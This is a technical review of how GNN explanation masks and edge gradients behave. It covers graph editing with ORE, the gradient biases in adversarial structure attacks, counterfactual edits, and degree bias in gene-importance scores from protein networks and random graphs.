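Editing a network is a harder test of edge scores than removing edges and rerunning the model. A program deletes or adds edges according to their scores, and researchers then measure something in the changed graph that doesn't depend on the GNN, such as the number of triangles. The edits succeed only if the GNN has learned the task, the scores predict what happens when an edge is removed completely, and the scores remain valid as other edges are removed. Bad edits can result if any of these conditions fails, so they aren't enough to show a structural bias.

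### How ORE chooses its edits

Loveland and Caceres designed ORE to make edits depend less on structural effects. It starts with a trained GNN, whose weights stay fixed, and a budget of deletions, and works in rounds:

1. Train a mask over the edges to raise an objective $P$, such as the probability of a class or the predicted distance between two nodes.
2. Sort the edges by mask value and delete those with the strongest case for deletion. In the experiments this was one edge per round.
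3. Run the GNN on the edited graph, so that the node vectors and gradients reflect the deletion, and go back to step 1 until the budget is spent.

If the graph has to stay connected, ORE keeps any edge whose deletion would split it and fixes that edge's mask value at 1.

The loss for the mask $M$ is $\mathcal L=-P-\lambda|M|$. The second term rewards large mask values, so under plain gradient descent an edge's value falls only if

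$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial M_{ij}}<-\lambda.$$

GNNExplainer's size penalty has the opposite effect, so an edge with almost no influence tends to lose its weight in GNNExplainer but keep it in ORE. Keeping the weight makes sense for editing, because deleting an irrelevant edge wastes part of the budget. Loveland and Caceres write that ORE edits the highest-scoring edges. Since training raises the mask values of edges that help the objective, a high score presumably means a low mask value.

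They give two reasons why this should reduce structural bias. First, a fixed threshold such as 0.5 falls in the middle of the ranking, where a small structural difference can decide which side an edge lands on, whereas an edge at the extreme is more likely to be there because it matters. Second, an edge's gradient depends on the other edges along the same route, so it is out of date once one of them is removed.

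The argument about extremes only works if structural effects are small compared with real importance, but they are not small in the paper's own derivation. With all mask weights at 1 and no noise, an edge from the target to a wrong-class neighbour with no other edges has a gradient of 2, because the target's own vector crosses the edge and returns. An edge two hops away that brings in a message from the right class has a gradient of only 1, so sorting puts the wrong-class edge first. Recomputing the gradients after a deletion elsewhere doesn't change this order, because the wrong-class edge is still attached to the target.

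### The four design tasks

Loveland and Caceres tested ORE on four tasks, each with a check that doesn't use the GNN. Besides Barabási–Albert (BA) graphs, they used Erdős–Rényi (ER) graphs, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, and stochastic block model (SBM) graphs, in which the probability of a link depends on the two nodes' groups.

| Task | Graphs | Deletions | Outside check |
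|---|---|---|---|
| Remove edges outside a planted shape | Trees with cycles or grids | 6 or 12 | Membership of each edge in a shape |
| Lengthen the shortest path between two nodes | BA, ER, SBM | 30 | Path length from graph software |
| Reduce the number of triangles | BA, ER, SBM | 20 | Triangle count from graph software |
| Make molecules less mutagenic | MUTAG | 5 | Removal of known mutagenic groups |

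The ORE experiments used three trained models per task and edited 50 test examples. ORE ran with four kinds of GNN: a GCN, GCNII, GraphSAGE (which treats a node's own vector separately from its neighbours') and a GCN that works in hyperbolic space. The baselines were random deletion, deletion by edge centrality (based on shortest paths) and CF-GNNExplainer, adapted to other objectives and to a fixed number of deletions.

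In the planted-shape task, nearly every version of ORE beat CF-GNNExplainer with the same GNN. With GCNII on the trees with grids, both methods removed a similar share of the edges outside the grids, but ORE kept about 10% more of the edges inside. This check applies the ground-truth standard, so deleting a shape edge counts as an error even if the GNN doesn't use that edge.

The table shows the baselines' average results for the other tasks, in percent. CF-GNNExplainer used a GCN here.

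| Method | Longer paths, ER | Longer paths, SBM | Fewer triangles, ER | Fewer triangles, SBM | Mutagenic bonds removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 0 | 0 | 29 | 38 | 48 |
| Edge centrality | 8 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 70 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 31 | 23 | 24 | 32 | 72 |

ORE could do much better, but its results depended heavily on the choice of GNN. One version lengthened paths in ER graphs by 74%, and with GCNII it removed 89% of the mutagenic bonds. Another version removed only 42% of the mutagenic bonds, fewer than random deletion did, and one lengthened paths in SBM graphs by 17%, less than CF-GNNExplainer did.

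CF-GNNExplainer did no better than chance on triangles. Random deletion is a strong baseline here because a triangle disappears if any of its three edges is deleted, so deleting 10% of the edges at random destroys about 27% of the triangles. ORE reached 41% in ER graphs and 52% in SBM graphs with at least one GNN, so some of the networks had learned something useful about triangles.

It is unclear how much the networks had learned. They predicted triangle counts with a typical error of 6, in graphs that had 20 to 25 triangles on average. If all the ER graphs had the same link probability, the counts would vary by about 6 from graph to graph, and a network that always predicted the average would do about as well. Edits in this task may therefore be wrong because the GNN can't count triangles, rather than because the mask misrepresents the GNN.

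### Better edits or less bias

The comparison with CF-GNNExplainer mostly tests the effect of recomputing ORE's gradients to score the edges again after every deletion. Sorting gives ORE no advantage here, because Loveland and Caceres adjusted CF-GNNExplainer's threshold until it made exactly the allowed number of deletions, which amounts to taking that many edges from one end of its ranking.

Scoring again after each deletion improves edits even when the scores contain no bias. Suppose two triangles share an edge, a third triangle lies elsewhere, and only two edges can be deleted. The shared edge closes two triangles and every other edge closes one, so the correct scores are 2 for the shared edge and 1 for the rest. A program that scores only once deletes the shared edge and then picks at random among the other seven. Four of those belonged to the two triangles already broken, so the second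 deletion is more likely than not to break no triangle. A program that scores again gives those four edges a score of 0 and breaks the third triangle.

The results are good evidence that refreshed gradients lead to better edits, but not that they reduce structural bias. Loveland and Caceres broke down mask scores by distance from the target, but they compared GCN with GCNII, not ORE with CF-GNNExplainer. They also suggest that ORE with a GCN may do well at lengthening paths because its reliance on degree suits that task. If so, the edits improved while the bias remained. A direct test would run ORE with and without refreshed scores and compare the distance and degree of the edges that each version wrongly deletes.

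### What attacks on graphs reveal about edge gradients

Attacks that alter a graph to make a GNN misclassify nodes also test whether edge gradients predict the effect of a real change. The attacks discussed here compute a gradient for every pair of nodes, including pairs with no edge, and add or delete the edge that looks most damaging. Researchers compute the gradients on a substitute GNN and measure success by how badly another GNN does after training on the altered graph.

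The gradients contain useful information. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCNs trained on the original Cora graph classified 81.7% of test nodes correctly. Random changes to 5% of the edges reduced this to 81.2%, while Meta-Self, an established gradient method, reduced it to 75.8%. That paper and two 2022 papers, all led by Zihan Liu, examined where such gradients are misleading.

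#### A yes-or-no edge as a continuous weight

In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) pointed out that attackers had treated an edge's gradient as constant between the weights 0 and 1. They proposed averaging the gradient at several intermediate weights, which approximates the true effect of adding or deleting the edge.

Computing this average for every pair of nodes is too slow, since Cora alone has about 3.7 million pairs. The method therefore uses the ordinary gradient to choose a shortlist of candidates and computes the average only for those. This leaves out any edge whose ordinary gradient is misleadingly small.

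They also retrained the same GNN 500 times from different random starts and recorded the gradients of two edges. The gradients averaged about 0.007 and 0.004, and changing the edge with the higher average did more damage. But the values overlapped so much that gradients from a single trained network could rank the two edges in the wrong order. An edge score can therefore be accurate for one network but not for another trained on the same data.

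#### The pull towards edges between classes

Earlier researchers had noticed that gradient-based attackers nearly always add edges instead of deleting them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, explained this with a node whose neighbours vote on its class. Suppose $n_1$ neighbours vote for class 1 and a smaller number $n_2$ for class 2, and let $n=n_1+n_2$. The confidence in class 1 is $n_1/n$. An attacker can lower it by adding an edge to a class 2 node or by weakening an edge to a class 1 node. For a small change $\delta$ in edge weight, the new confidence is

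$$p_{\text{add}}=\frac{n_1}{n+\delta},\qquad p_{\text{weaken}}=\frac{n_1-\delta}{n-\delta}.$$

The corresponding gradients have sizes $n_1/n^2$ and $n_2/n^2$. Because $n_1$ is larger, the gradient favours adding an edge between classes.

This preference can disappear when whole edges are added or deleted. If the vote is 3 to 2, adding an edge lowers the confidence from 3/5 to 3/6 and deleting one lowers it to 2/4, so both end at 0.5, even though the gradient is 1.5 times as large for adding (0.12) as for weakening (0.08). If the vote is 4 to 1, adding an edge lowers the confidence 2.7 times as much as deleting one, while the gradient is 4 times as large. So the preference for edges between classes partly reflects how the model behaves and partly comes from treating an edge as a continuous weight.

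In this example, the gradient's error depends on degree. The gradient overstates the effect of an addition by a factor of $(n+1)/n$ and understates the effect of a deletion by a factor of $n/(n-1)$. At a node with three neighbours these factors are 1.33 and 1.5, but at a node with 50 neighbours both are about 1.02. An editor that relies on gradients will therefore underrate deletions mainly at nodes with few edges. This doesn't apply to masks that act on the messages after averaging.

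#### Larger gradients at uncertain nodes

The loss function can also distort the scores when many nodes contribute to them. Attackers usually tried to raise the cross-entropy $-\log p$, where $p$ is a node's confidence, the probability of the class that the network originally predicted for it. The derivative of this loss with respect to $p$ has size $1/p$, which is 10 at a confidence of 0.1 and 2.5 at 0.4. So the attacker keeps changing edges around nodes that the network already misclassifies, and neglects nodes that it could still flip.

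As a correction, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023 to lower $p$ itself instead of its logarithm, which removes the factor $1/p$. But the gradient still depends on confidence, because the probability responds most strongly to the raw score near 0.5. With two classes, the gradient on an edge is the gradient on the raw score multiplied by the following factors.

| Confidence $p$ | Cross-entropy, $1-p$ | Probability, $p(1-p)$ |
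|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The corrected objective therefore favours nodes near the decision boundary, where an edit is most likely to change the class. After changes to 5% of the edges, the attack with this objective reduced the accuracy of GCNs to 71.4% on Cora, compared with 75.8% for Meta-Self, and to 55.8% on Citeseer, compared with 60.4%. It also left fewer nodes with very high or very low confidence, as expected if the correction spreads the edits more evenly. However, Meta-Self did more damage to GraphSAGE on a network of political blogs.

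This confidence bias does not change the order of the edges when a mask explains one node in a two-class problem, because the factor is the same for every edge. But when one mask explains many nodes, the cross-entropy gives edges around uncertain nodes larger gradients, even if those edges affect the raw scores no more than edges elsewhere.

### A signed mask with whole edges

The newer *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) searches for a few edge additions and deletions that change a node's predicted class, without using fractional edges during the search. Some predictions can't change without additions. In one of the paper's datasets, an artificial graph of loan applicants, approval requires an income above 5 and a degree above 3. An applicant with an income of 6 and three edges is rejected because her degree is too low, and deleting edges would only lower it further.

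Each candidate edit has a mask value between −1 and 1 that starts at 0. Values above 0.5 become additions, values below −0.5 become deletions, and values in between change nothing. The program keeps at most five edits by default, runs the GNN on the resulting graph, and updates the mask as if the values had not been rounded. Its loss also penalises the number of edits and implausible changes in degree or clustering. Finally, the program tries undoing each edit, starting with the least important, and discards those not needed to keep the new prediction.

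Zhang and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the gradients in this scheme capture the full effect of adding or deleting an edge. Although the GNN only receives whole edges, the gradient is still a derivative at the current graph, so in the 3-to-2 vote it would still favour the addition. The scheme does provide a check, because the next run shows the effect of the real edit.

In their experiments, training CF-GNNExplainer's soft mask was often unstable in networks with attention. Their explanation is that the mask value $e_{ij}$ enters the attention score, $z_{ij}=s_{ij}+b\,e_{ij}$, and the softmax then turns the scores at node $i$ into shares. The derivative of an edge's share $\alpha_{ij}$ with respect to its own score is

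$$\frac{\partial\alpha_{ij}}{\partial z_{ij}}=\alpha_{ij}(1-\alpha_{ij}).$$

If node $i$ has $N$ similar neighbours, each share is about $1/N$. The derivative is also about $1/N$ when $N$ is large. It is 0.22 for three neighbours and 0.01 for 100, so the gradient vanishes fastest at nodes with many edges.

A small gradient at such a node is largely correct about the model. Raising one share lowers all the others, so the effect on the node's output depends on how far the edge's message $m_j$ differs from the weighted average $\bar m$ of all the messages. The gradient with respect to the attention score and the effect of deleting the edge are

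$$\alpha_{ij}(m_j-\bar m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{ij}}(m_j-\bar m).$$

With 100 similar neighbours, these differ by only 1%. One edge among 100 does have little influence, but the small gradient is still a practical problem because training may stop before any of the hub's edges crosses the threshold for deletion.

Another defect of the soft mask in this formula is that a mask value of 0 doesn't remove the edge, which still gets a share based on $s_{ij}$. This could have contributed to CF-GNNExplainer's failure in these networks, regardless of node degree.

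The experiments don't show how much the vanishing gradient matters, because Zhang and colleagues did not break down their results by node degree. On the loan data, ATEX-CF changed the prediction for 47% of targets with a GAT and 44% with a graph transformer, while CF-GNNExplainer produced no usable results. But ATEX-CF also did better with a GCN, which has no attention softmax, changing the prediction for 68% of targets compared with 45% for CF-GNNExplainer.

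Additions probably account for much of that lead. When Zhang and colleagues penalized additions heavily enough to rule them out, the share of changed predictions on Cora fell from 70% to 42%. CF-GNNExplainer, which can only delete edges, reached 49% with a smaller budget. The comparison is not quite fair to ATEX-CF, whose plausibility penalty discourages some deletions, but it provides no evidence that the signed mask is better at choosing which edges to delete. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also found CF-GNNExplainer exceptionally reliable at changing predictions on most node-classification datasets, with few deletions. Soft masks are therefore not a poor choice in general.

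### How high degree can both raise and lower a gradient

The vanishing gradients and the theoretical preference for high-degree neighbours concern different edges and different networks, so they need not conflict. Loveland and Caceres consider an edge that carries a message from a hub to the target, in a network that sums messages without normalising them. The hub's message can be large because it combines evidence from many nodes. Zhang and colleagues consider an edge that carries a message into a node with many neighbours, where attention divides a fixed total weight among them.

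The earlier worked example shows both effects. With a sum, the arc from the hub to the target has four times the gradient of the arc from the two-edge neighbour. With a mean, which is what attention computes when all shares are equal, the arc from the hub no longer has the larger gradient, and a same-class arc into the hub has a fifth of the gradient of one into the two-edge neighbour.

A study of degree bias has to record the degrees of the sending and receiving nodes separately. If a network averages messages from neighbours, an edge between a hub with 100 neighbours and a node with two carries about half of the low-degree node's incoming messages but only a hundredth of the hub's. A high score for that edge can therefore be correct when the low-degree node is the target, and a low score can be correct when the hub is.

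## Edge and feature masks in biological and random networks

Biologists who train GNNs on protein networks usually want to know which genes drive a disease, but they have no planted ground truth to check the explainer's scores against. Many well-known disease genes are also hubs, so an explainer that merely favours hubs would find many of them, and its results would appear biologically meaningful.

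### Gene scores in breast-cancer data

In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a GNN to distinguish 1,109 breast tumour samples from 113 samples of adjacent normal tissue. Each node is a protein whose only feature is the expression (activity) of its gene in the sample. The edges are the 100,000 most reliable physical interactions in STRING, a database of protein associations. The network has three layers, sums messages without degree normalisation and averages the final node vectors. Its balanced accuracy on validation data was 89.7%.

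The explainers were saliency, integrated gradients, LRP and GNNExplainer. All four scored genes, not edges, so GNNExplainer trained a mask over the expression values. Getting gene scores from an edge mask would require combining the scores of each gene's edges. Adding them up would favour hubs, because a gene with 100 edges would score ten times as high as one with ten even if all the edges had the same score.

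Higgins and colleagues averaged each gene's absolute score over the samples and then computed a hub score for every gene $g$:

$$\mathrm{Hub}(g)=\frac{\bar s_1+\bar s_2}{2\,\bar s_{\ge 3}}.$$

Here $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_2$ are the average scores of the genes one and two hops from $g$, and $\bar s_{\ge3}$ is the average for all genes further away. The score of $g$ itself does not count.

They also tested the explainers on small artificial graphs in which they knew the relevant nodes. The table shows those nodes' share of the total score, next to the share they would get if every node scored the same.

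| Relevant nodes | Equal scores | GNNExplainer | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 5 of 12, a connected module | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 5 of 12, a chain with rising signal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

GNNExplainer ranked a relevant node first in at least 90% of the test graphs, but its scores were barely more concentrated than equal scores would be. This fits the earlier finding that a mask trained with default settings loses most of the information about size. Averaging such scores over a neighbourhood, as the hub score does, can't recover that information.

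### A high rank correlation with a low R-squared

For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between a gene's hub score and its degree was 0.72. But in a linear regression, the logarithm of degree explained only about 20% of the variance in hub score ($R^2 = 0.196$). Higgins and colleagues conclude that degree strongly influences the ranking but not the size of the scores.

The two measures can differ this much because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the genes, while $R^2$ depends on how well a straight line fits the scores. Suppose ten genes have degrees 1 to 10, and each has ten times the hub score of the one before. The rank correlation is 1 because degree determines the order completely. But $R^2$ is only 0.33, because nearly all the variance comes from the top gene, and a straight line can't fit both that gene and the others well.

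The real hub scores also have extreme values, especially in the "consensus" scores that combine several explainers. In the consensus with tuned weights, TP53 ranked fifth with a hub score of 1,071, while ESR1 ranked 70th with 76. $R^2$ was 0.023, which Higgins and colleagues take as a sign that combining explainers greatly reduces the influence of degree. But the rank correlation with degree rose to 0.79, which suggests the opposite. Based on the squared rank correlation, degree explains 62% of the variance in ranks for the tuned consensus and 52% for integrated gradients. The ranks matter more here because researchers pick candidate genes from the top of a ranking.

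The same problem weakens their correction for degree. They subtracted the hub score that the regression predicts from each gene's actual hub score, and TP53 stayed fifth. If the regression used natural logarithms, it predicts a score of about 25 for a gene with TP53's 2,055 partners, and subtracting 25 from TP53's actual score of 1,071 changes little. For integrated gradients, whose scores are less extreme, the correction moved BRCA1 from rank 900 to rank 2,037 among roughly 11,000 genes.

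GNNExplainer had an $R^2$ of 0.085 with a negative slope, so genes with more partners tended to get lower hub scores. Higgins and colleagues describe this as a strong reliance on degree, though the dependence does not favor hubs.

### The peak next to the hub

Higgins and colleagues also averaged the gene scores by distance from four well-known cancer genes: TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC. The table shows three of these profiles.

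| Hops from the gene | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, BRCA1 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.0014 | 0.00013 |
| Integrated gradients, ESR1 | 0 | 0.093 | 0.017 | 0.0008 | 0.00013 |
| GNNExplainer, BRCA1 | 0 | 0.0046 | 0.0196 | 0.0536 | 0.0657 |

Integrated gradients scores peaked one hop from the gene and then fell steeply. Higgins and colleagues call this an "eye-of-the-storm" profile and consider it a signature of disease-associated hubs. They report a similar but flatter profile for LRP, although LRP scores around BRCA1 were higher at two hops than at one. GNNExplainer scores rose with distance from the gene.

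The zero scores at the centre of the network are probably an artefact. Integrated gradients multiply an average gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline, which is normally zero. An average absolute score of exactly 0 means that this product was zero in every sample. The gradients themselves were not zero, since ESR1 had a saliency score of 0.040. Most likely, the four genes had input expression values of zero, perhaps because of missing data. LRP and GNNExplainer also give a zero input a score of zero, and both gave these genes zero scores. Real expression values of zero are implausible, because ESR1 encodes the oestrogen receptor, which most breast tumours produce. The hub score excludes the central gene, so this problem affects it less directly.

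The peak comes from a minority of the neighbours. With integrated gradients, BRCA1 and its neighbours scored on average 4.4 times as high as other genes, but the AUC-ROC was 0.26, far below chance. Genes in this neighbourhood therefore tended to rank low, and a few very high scores raised the average.

This GNN classifies whole samples, so it has no target node, and every gene's final vector counts equally in the average. The fall beyond the peak therefore isn't caused by influence fading with distance from a target node, an effect that earlier sections traced to the model itself. The kind of gene, however, changes with distance from a hub. Well-connected genes tend to lie within a hop or two, and poorly connected ones further out.

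A simplified version of the network shows why this matters. Suppose every vector is a single number, there are no ReLUs, and each layer multiplies a node's own value by $r$ and the sum of its neighbours' values by $w$. The gradient of the average output with respect to the expression of gene $u$ is then

$$\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom3k\,w^k r^{3-k}\,n_k(u),$$

where $N$ is the number of genes and $n_k(u)$ is the number of walks of $k$ steps that start at $u$. For one step, this is simply the degree. If $w$ and $r$ are positive, well-connected genes have more influence on the output whatever their role in cancer, and an accurate explainer has to give them higher scores.

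Gene expression probably also contributes to the degree dependence of integrated gradients. In this simplified network, the integrated-gradients score is the gradient multiplied by the gene's expression, so very active genes score highly. The 100 genes with the highest hub scores under integrated gradients were rich in genes for making proteins, including those of the ribosome. Ribosomal genes are among the most active in any cell, and their proteins have many partners. Saliency doesn't multiply by expression, and its hub scores had an $R^2$ of practically zero with log-degree. This suggests that much of the degree dependence comes from highly expressed genes that happen to be well connected.

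### Degree as a cause and as a confounder

Even a real preference for hubs would not necessarily be an error. A protein with many partners takes part in many processes, so damage to it can do more harm. Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026), in *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, name p53 (encoded by TP53) and AKT as hubs that are central to cell survival. On this view, degree is part of why a gene matters, and removing its influence from the scores would discard real information.

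But recorded degree also reflects how often researchers have studied a protein. *A comparative study of cancer proteins in the human protein-protein interaction network* found an average of 25.4 partners for cancer proteins and 8.3 for control proteins. Schaefer, Serrano and Andrade-Navarro (2015), in *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements*, also found a highly significant difference. But when they compared cancer proteins with others that researchers had tested for partners about equally often, the difference in average degree was no longer significant ($p=0.063$). The difference in median degree was significant ($p<0.01$), and three individual cancer types, including breast cancer, also showed a significant difference. So cancer proteins may well have more partners, but much of the apparent gap exists because researchers study them more.

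Uneven research attention can create hubs even among proteins that don't interact. Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, simulated experiments on proteins with no real interactions. They gave the tests a small false-positive rate and tested each protein as often as real laboratories had. The resulting network had the same kind of hubs as published networks.

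A correlation between hub scores and degree is therefore compatible with several explanations:

- The explainer overrates hubs compared with their effect on the model's output.
- The model relies on hubs, and the explainer reports this correctly.
- Hubs really do matter more in breast cancer.
- The database lists too many partners for famous genes.

To distinguish between these four explanations, researchers have to change something and see whether the scores change with it. They can't do this by adding more samples or explainers to the same kind of study. The high rankings of TP53 and BRCA1 don't help either, because all four explanations predict them.

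### Rewiring the network while keeping every degree

The most direct control keeps each gene's number of partners but changes which genes they are. Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, describe a standard way to do this. A program picks two edges at random, say $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$, and replaces them with $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$, unless this would create a duplicate edge or a self-loop. After many swaps, every node still has its original degree, but most of the original links are gone.

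One control for the breast-cancer study would be to retrain the GNN on many rewired networks and recompute the hub scores each time. If TP53 scored as highly with 2,055 random partners as with its real ones, its score would not be evidence about its particular role in the cell. A sharp drop would mean that the real partners matter. Comparing TP53 with other genes of the same degree is harder, because hardly any have so many partners. Higgins and colleagues ran neither control, though they call for degree-matched ones before anyone draws conclusions about mechanisms.

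*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses a cheaper version. It keeps the explainer's scores fixed, compares them with 999 rewired gene networks, and computes

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{rewired networks that match or beat the real one}\}}{1000}.$$

Applying this to hub scores would show whether high-scoring genes cluster around TP53 more than expected from its degree, but not whether the GNN had learned anything from the real links, because the GNN never receives a rewired network.

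Retraining on rewired networks is feasible. *TGBWDriver* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this with a GNN that predicts cancer genes, including breast cancer genes. Its predictions became significantly worse, so the model depended on the real links. But the paper tested predictions, not explanations, and an explainer can overstate the importance of hubs even when the model uses real links.

Another control keeps the network but shuffles the patients' labels, so that there is nothing real to learn. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, applied it to P-NET, which is not a GNN but has layers that follow known links between genes and pathways. They retrained P-NET about 50 times on prostate-cancer data with shuffled labels. The importance scores still followed a reproducible pattern, which correlated at 0.48 with the scores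 from the real labels. TP53 scored lower with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, while AR, a gene with a well-established role in prostate cancer, scored much higher. Although P-NET already adjusts its scores for degree, the network's structure still influenced them.

Neither control corrects the study bias in the database. A rewired network keeps every gene's degree, including degrees inflated by years of research attention, and Allemailem and colleagues consider this bias the hardest to remove afterwards. Repeating the analysis on a network from systematic screens would help because, as Zietz and colleagues point out, a gene's degree in such a network correlates little with the number of publications about it.

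Checking scores against the model is a separate and easier task. Passigan and Kellis (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling*, scored the individual messages in a GNN that infers which gene an experiment has switched off. Across 333 cases, the scores corresponded on average to the effects of deleting messages. Yet on new cell types, a comparison model that processes each gene separately, without edges, predicted slightly better than the GNN. So the edge scores can be informative about this model even where the edges did not improve its predictions.

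### Feature masks on random graphs

Random graphs avoid the uncertainty about biology because the researchers who generate them know exactly how the classes differ. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to four layers to tell Erdős–Rényi graphs from Barabási–Albert graphs. Each node had four features: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked) and its core number. A node's core number is the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ edges within that subgraph.

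All the graph neural networks reached 100% accuracy. GNNExplainer then trained a mask over the four features rather than the edges. The two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distribution, so Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to score highest. In GCNs and GATs, the neighbours' degree and the core number usually scored as high as degree or higher. The scores also changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed.

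The disagreement with graph theory is weaker evidence against the masks than it seems. All the graphs have 300 nodes and about 900 edges, so the average degree is about six in both classes. These GNNs average over nodes before they classify a graph, and average core number separates the classes where average degree can't. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node brings three edges, no node has a core number above 3, whereas most nodes in an Erdős–Rényi graph of this density have a core number of 4. Neighbours' degrees also differ between the classes, because many nodes in a Barabási–Albert graph link to a hub. A mask that ranks core number and neighbours' degrees above a node's own degree may therefore correctly show which features the model uses.

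The only result that agreed with theory was the low score of the clustering coefficient, and that could simply be due to the feature's scale. The coefficient lies between 0 and 1, while the degrees can be much larger. If the features were not rescaled, masking the coefficient would change the input less, so its gradient could be small.

A harder task used rewired versions of four real networks, including a protein network and one of US airports. One class kept only the number of nodes and edges, another kept every node's degree, and a third also kept how often nodes of one degree link to nodes of another. Accuracy was again perfect, and the feature scores varied even more with the number of layers. The third kind of rewiring could also serve as a stricter control for the breast-cancer study, since it would preserve any tendency of hubs to be linked, or not linked, to other hubs.

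The variation with the seed is the more serious problem. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov offer two explanations but can't separate them. Retraining may produce a network that relies on other features, so different masks would be correct, or GNNExplainer may produce a different mask for the same behaviour. Running GNNExplainer several times on one trained network would measure how much of the variation comes from GNNExplainer, and comparing the averages of such runs across retrained networks would show how much the networks differ.

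Edge masks can also vary for both reasons, since their rankings change between runs on one network and edge gradients change when the network is retrained. But the random-graph study can't show whether edge masks favour certain positions, because it used a feature mask, which doesn't assign weights to edges. Comparing an edge mask with a ground truth on these graphs wouldn't have settled the question either, because the classes differ in their overall structure and no particular set of edges is the right answer.
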